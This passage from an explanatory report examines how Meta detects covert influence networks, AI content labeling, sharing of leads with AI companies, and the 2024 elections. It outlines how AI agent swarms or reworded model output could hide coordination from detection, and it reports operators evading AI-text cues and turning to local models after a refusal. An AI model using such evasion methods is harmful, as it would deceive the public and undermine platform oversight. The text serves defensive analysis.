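Operators can weaken those signals too, by hiring real people. The larger of the two African operations in the December 2025 report had 67 Facebook accounts and 70 Pages, with about 621,400 followers, and spent around $107,300 on ads. Its freelancers, some of whom advertised on the job site Upwork, brought their own established accounts and knowledge of local politics. Meta acknowledged that this let the Russian sponsors outsource acquiring and disguising accounts, the steps it detects most easily. When Meta removed one freelancer, the sponsors quickly found another.

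The freelancers worked separately and probably received their instructions outside Meta's platforms. Meta could link them partly because they ran the same or slightly altered ads, often within two days of one another, and used the same odd spellings, such as "4ng0la" and "fr@nce." Meta's case summary doesn't mention AI, but a sponsor with a language model could give each freelancer a differently worded ad and stagger the dates. Meta would then have much less evidence of coordination, even though real people were still running the Pages.

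Researchers worry most about AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that run their own accounts and coordinate with little human direction. In August 2026, Meta described agents that plan, carry out long tasks and adapt to feedback as a "qualitative shift" and said it must prepare its defenses for it.

A swarm would be easier to detect if its accounts promoted one another, because they would create the same kind of links as the Israeli network. If each agent instead befriended different real people and ignored the other agents, there might be no such links to find. An agent that made genuine friends over time would also look more genuine to Xu and colleagues' classifier. Human operators rarely have time to do this for thousands of personas, but software might.

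Goldstein notes that operators want their posts to spread but also want to avoid attention, and that the precautions they take to avoid it reduce their reach. One network in India showed its posts only to the friends of its accounts, which hid them from investigators and from most of the intended audience. A swarm would face the same tension, since it would lose reach if its accounts avoided promoting one another. It could compensate by adding accounts, but registering and connecting each one can leave technical traces. The supply of convincing accounts may therefore limit such an operation more than the quality of its writing.

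Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use these agents at scale, and that human, technical and organizational obstacles still prevented full automation. This is useful evidence about the operations Meta can see, but a swarm that hid its coordination well would be among the least likely to appear in Meta's reports.

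## What the argument means for AI labels, information sharing and the 2024 elections

Meta identifies covert networks by their behavior, so it doesn't need AI labels to find them. Labels would also be a poor starting point because they appear on so much other content. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), users saw the "AI info" label on more than 360 million items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. The covert networks in Meta's reports mostly have tens or hundreds of accounts, so they can have produced only a tiny fraction of those items.

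Labels serve a different purpose, which is to show viewers what they are looking at. Meta can also label a deepfake that a real person posts under their own name, which the CIB rule doesn't cover. Finding fake accounts doesn't help a voter misled by such a video, so the case for judging behavior isn't a reason to drop labels.

### How Meta's labeling rules developed

Meta started with political ads. Since January 2024, it has required advertisers to disclose when an ad about politics or a social issue uses realistic, digitally created or altered images, video or audio to show something that did not happen or someone who does not exist. Meta can reject an ad that lacks the disclosure and penalize advertisers who repeatedly omit it. Under a separate rule, if an ad made with Meta's own AI tools contains a realistic AI-made person, Meta puts a label next to the word "Sponsored" (Meta, 2025).

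The rules for ordinary posts grew out of a dispute over a video made without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user looped a real clip of President Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers to suggest inappropriate behavior. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed with Meta that the clip did not break its policy on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. In February 2024 the Board advised Meta to label misleading media instead of removing it.

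Meta began adding labels more widely that May. The first label, "Made with AI," annoyed photographers whose lightly retouched pictures received it, and in July Meta renamed it "AI info." In September Meta moved the label into a menu for content that people had only edited with AI. It was still there in 2026, according to Meta's help page.

Users rarely interact with the label. In those 29 days of October 2024, Facebook users saw it more than 380 billion times and clicked or otherwise acted on it about 26 million times, or roughly once in 15,000 views. The label can inform people who never click it, but these figures don't show whether it changed what anyone believed.

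### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook Page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, with overlaid text presenting it as live footage from Haifa. The Page had 161,000 followers, and the video drew more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it. One of Meta's automated systems put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it.

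According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), Meta could not label the video automatically because its system read only the markers that many AI tools embed in still images. For video and audio, Meta relied on people to disclose AI use. It also had a stronger "High Risk AI" label for media that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, but only its in-house policy staff could apply it, and they did not examine the post until the Board took up the case. The Board ruled that the video should have carried that label.

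The case partly supports Meta's argument about behavior. The Oversight Board pointed out that a Page already lying about being a news outlet would not admit to using AI. When the Board asked who was running the Page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts: one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because its owner also had a disabled account, and one for artificially inflating engagement. This also removed the Page and the video. The Board concluded that accurate enforcement of the behavior rules could have prevented the harm, whereas measures aimed at content often fail.

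But Meta hadn't noticed the behavior either. It had activated its crisis protocol for the war, the Page was popular and users had complained, yet it looked into the accounts only because the Board asked. (Meta acted under its spam and identity rules and did not call this a CIB network.)

The Board also wanted a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content. Meta declined in May 2026. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board called this a missed opportunity. By September the Board was describing Meta's deepfake rules as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*).

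Meta tightened its AI labeling rules on 2 December 2026 and now requires people to label realistic AI-generated images, as it already did for video and audio. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta will limit the reach of unlabeled content it detects and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. A creator can restore a post's reach by disclosing the use of AI or winning a review. The change took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

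### Text, and operators who don't disclose

European law goes further than Meta on text. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set its transparency duties to start on 2 August 2026. Companies that make AI generators must mark the output so that machines can recognize it as AI-generated, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Unlike these duties, Meta's labeling rule also covers a private person who posts a deepfake for fun.

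| Rule | AI-written text | An operator who doesn't disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's political-ad rule, from January 2024 | Not covered | Meta can reject the ad if it notices |
| "AI info" label, as of March 2026 | Not covered | Images with embedded markers get a label; video and audio usually don't |
| "High Risk AI" label | Not covered | Meta's policy staff can add the label after a review |
| Meta's rule of 2 December 2026 | Not covered | Meta limits the reach of content it detects |
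| EU AI Act | Covered in part | Authorities can impose fines if they can identify and reach the operator |

The gap for text matters because much of what covert networks produce is text, including STOIC's comments and the automated replies of the Israel-based operation that Meta removed in 2026. A text label would also be easy to evade. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operator who asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes because readers associate them with AI. A Ghanaian news site published one of the operator's articles with the dashes deleted and the sentences garbled.

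Operators ignore the advertising rules too. According to Meta's August 2026 report, the small Russian network that targeted Hungary's 2026 election ran undeclared political ads to bring AI-generated material from its fake news sites onto Facebook. Meta had stopped accepting political ads in the EU in October 2025, so declaring these ads would have kept them off the platform. Disclosure rules mostly affect people who are willing to follow them, so to stop the others Meta has to detect either the AI or the fake accounts.

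### What each company can see

An AI company can sometimes see an operation before any platform does, because the operator asks its model to write the posts before publishing them. The company can see the operator's instructions, the drafts and the language the operator works in. Meta sees the accounts that publish the posts, the devices behind those accounts and the money spent on ads. Neither company can see the whole operation, so a lead from one can be very useful to the other.

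In late 2025 Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages that posed as local news sources in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. About 30,000 accounts followed the Pages. Meta's March 2026 report says the operators used AI for profile photos, branding and ads, and that Meta passed its findings to OpenAI.

OpenAI traced some of the material to a ChatGPT account that probably belonged to someone in Russia. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted Russian instructions and detailed edits from a manager, which Meta could hardly have seen on Facebook. The user also generated long articles for African news websites. Many carried the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin," who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that he existed. Removing the Facebook Pages would not have exposed this part of the operation.

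OpenAI also passed information to Meta, in the case of the fake "International Burke Institute." OpenAI began with AI-generated social media posts and followed them to the institute's website. Its tip led Meta to 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Meta emphasized the institute's AI-made analysts, whereas OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, and that OpenAI's models had not generated the articles on the website. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, compared with about 200 for its Facebook Pages, so Meta's figures alone would have made the campaign look much smaller.

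Each AI company sees less of an operation when the operators divide the work among several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that more of the groups it banned were doing this. The operator behind the African articles, for example, asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. Other AI companies also share leads. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company gives intelligence to authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

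Information sharing helps less against operators who run a model on their own computers. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. If an operator uses only locally run models, no AI company sees the prompts, and a platform has to rely on the traces the accounts leave.

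### Published clues and government tips

Meta also publishes threat indicators, such as domain names, that help others find the same operation. It posts them on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, and arranges them by the steps of the kill chain. By February 2025, its Doppelganger list had more than 6,000 entries. Other companies can search their own records for those domains without waiting for a private tip.

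The lists are less useful for checking Meta's work. For a network run from Benin, Meta's February 2025 report names a web domain and an X account but gives only the number of Facebook accounts and Pages. Vetted researchers can study the public posts of removed networks in a separate archive, but other readers can't see most of the evidence that connected the accounts. Publishing more of it would help outsiders judge the method but also show operators which mistakes to avoid.

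Tips also help only if someone acts on them. In August 2024, Agranovich said that people Meta had dealt with at X were no longer in those jobs. Many of the operations in Meta's reports also used X, so losing those contacts could leave part of a network running after Meta removed the rest.

The US government was a less dependable partner than Meta's peers in these years. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana restricted officials' contacts with social media companies, in a lawsuit that accused the government of pressuring platforms to censor Americans. Federal agencies stopped sharing information about foreign election interference with Meta that month, the company disclosed in November. The Supreme Court suspended the restrictions in October 2023 and rejected the lawsuit in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Meta credited the FBI with prompting one of the investigations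 in its August 2024 report, so tips had resumed by that summer.

The Trump administration then closed much of the government's system for countering foreign influence. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department shut its office for countering foreign propaganda that April. In its August 2026 report, Meta doesn't credit a US government tip in any of the nine case studies, although it doesn't say how five of the investigations began. Cooperation on fraud continued. The same report describes an operation with the US Justice Department, the Thai police and other companies that removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and contributed to 63 arrests.

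In August 2024 Franklin and colleagues wrote that Meta has trouble connecting real people to a Russian campaign when its operators recruit them outside Meta's apps. A government might find the connection through evidence Meta can't get, such as a wiretap or a seized phone. Meta therefore most needs outside help with operations that leave few traces on its platform.

### The 2024 elections

In their August 2024 report, Dvilyanski, Franklin and others predicted that, before the US vote in November, Russian operations would support American candidates who opposed aid to Ukraine and attack those who favored it. They also asked people not to exaggerate such campaigns, because the operators benefit from seeming powerful.

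Some of what Meta then found was feeble. The operators in Benin used one Page, which had a single follower, to advertise a website that imitated Kamala Harris's campaign site and invented policy positions for her. Meta stopped the ads and blocked the website.

A network in Ghana, which looked much bigger, used a fictitious youth movement to support Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia in the December 2024 presidential election. OpenAI discovered that the network's comments were AI-generated and alerted Meta, which removed 42 Facebook accounts, 33 Instagram accounts and one Page before the vote. About 880,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, but the vast majority were outside Ghana, and Meta suspected that the operators had used fake engagement.

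In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that Meta had removed about 20 new covert influence operations worldwide that year. He also said that during the major elections, AI content about politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated. OpenAI reported in October that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, and that those posting about elections had not gone viral or built lasting audiences. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during the British, French and European elections, and found no evidence that AI had changed the results.

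These findings all indicate that AI did not overwhelm the elections, but they don't establish how many networks used it. Meta's 20 operations include some with no known use of AI, and OpenAI's total includes both hackers and propagandists. The 1% figure covers only material that fact-checkers rated. Meta sends them more than they can review, and the Haifa video would have been missing from such a count despite its 700,000 views. Meta also can't repeat the measurement in the United States, because it announced the end of fact-checking there in January 2025.

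The evidence that AI-assisted networks reached few people is better, because OpenAI and the London researchers looked beyond Meta's apps. But low reach wasn't true of all covert campaigns. Doppelganger's ads reached tens of millions of accounts in Europe before the 2024 vote, with little apparent help from AI.

It is much harder to say whether Meta's defenses kept the reach low. AI-written propaganda may simply have failed to interest anyone. In a later Russian operation, OpenAI matched six posts on X to a batch that ChatGPT had written from a single prompt. The most popular, from an account with over 600,000 followers, received more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, received 57. An operator with no audience will usually fail whether or not a platform intervenes. Operators may also have had little need for AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan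 of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, found no intent to deceive in half of them, and argued that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The best evidence that Meta's defenses had an effect comes from Doppelganger. Its operators stopped posting links to their fake news sites on Meta's apps, apparently because Meta kept blocking the domains, but they kept the sites online. In mid-November 2024 they also paused their targeting of the United States, Ukraine and Poland on Meta's apps, while outside reporting suggested that they continued on other platforms. The end of the US election can't fully explain a pause that affected only Meta. The defenses probably made Meta's apps less useful to the operation, but they may also have pushed some of the activity to other platforms, which would have protected Meta's users without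 reducing the total amount of propaganda.

On 30 April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act, partly because it suspected that Meta was doing too little about deceptive advertising and disinformation. The act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce such risks, so Meta could block most of an operation's ads and still fall short if the rest reached millions of people. A platform that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta on researchers' access to data and on its systems for reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions. Those findings did not settle the question of deceptive advertising.
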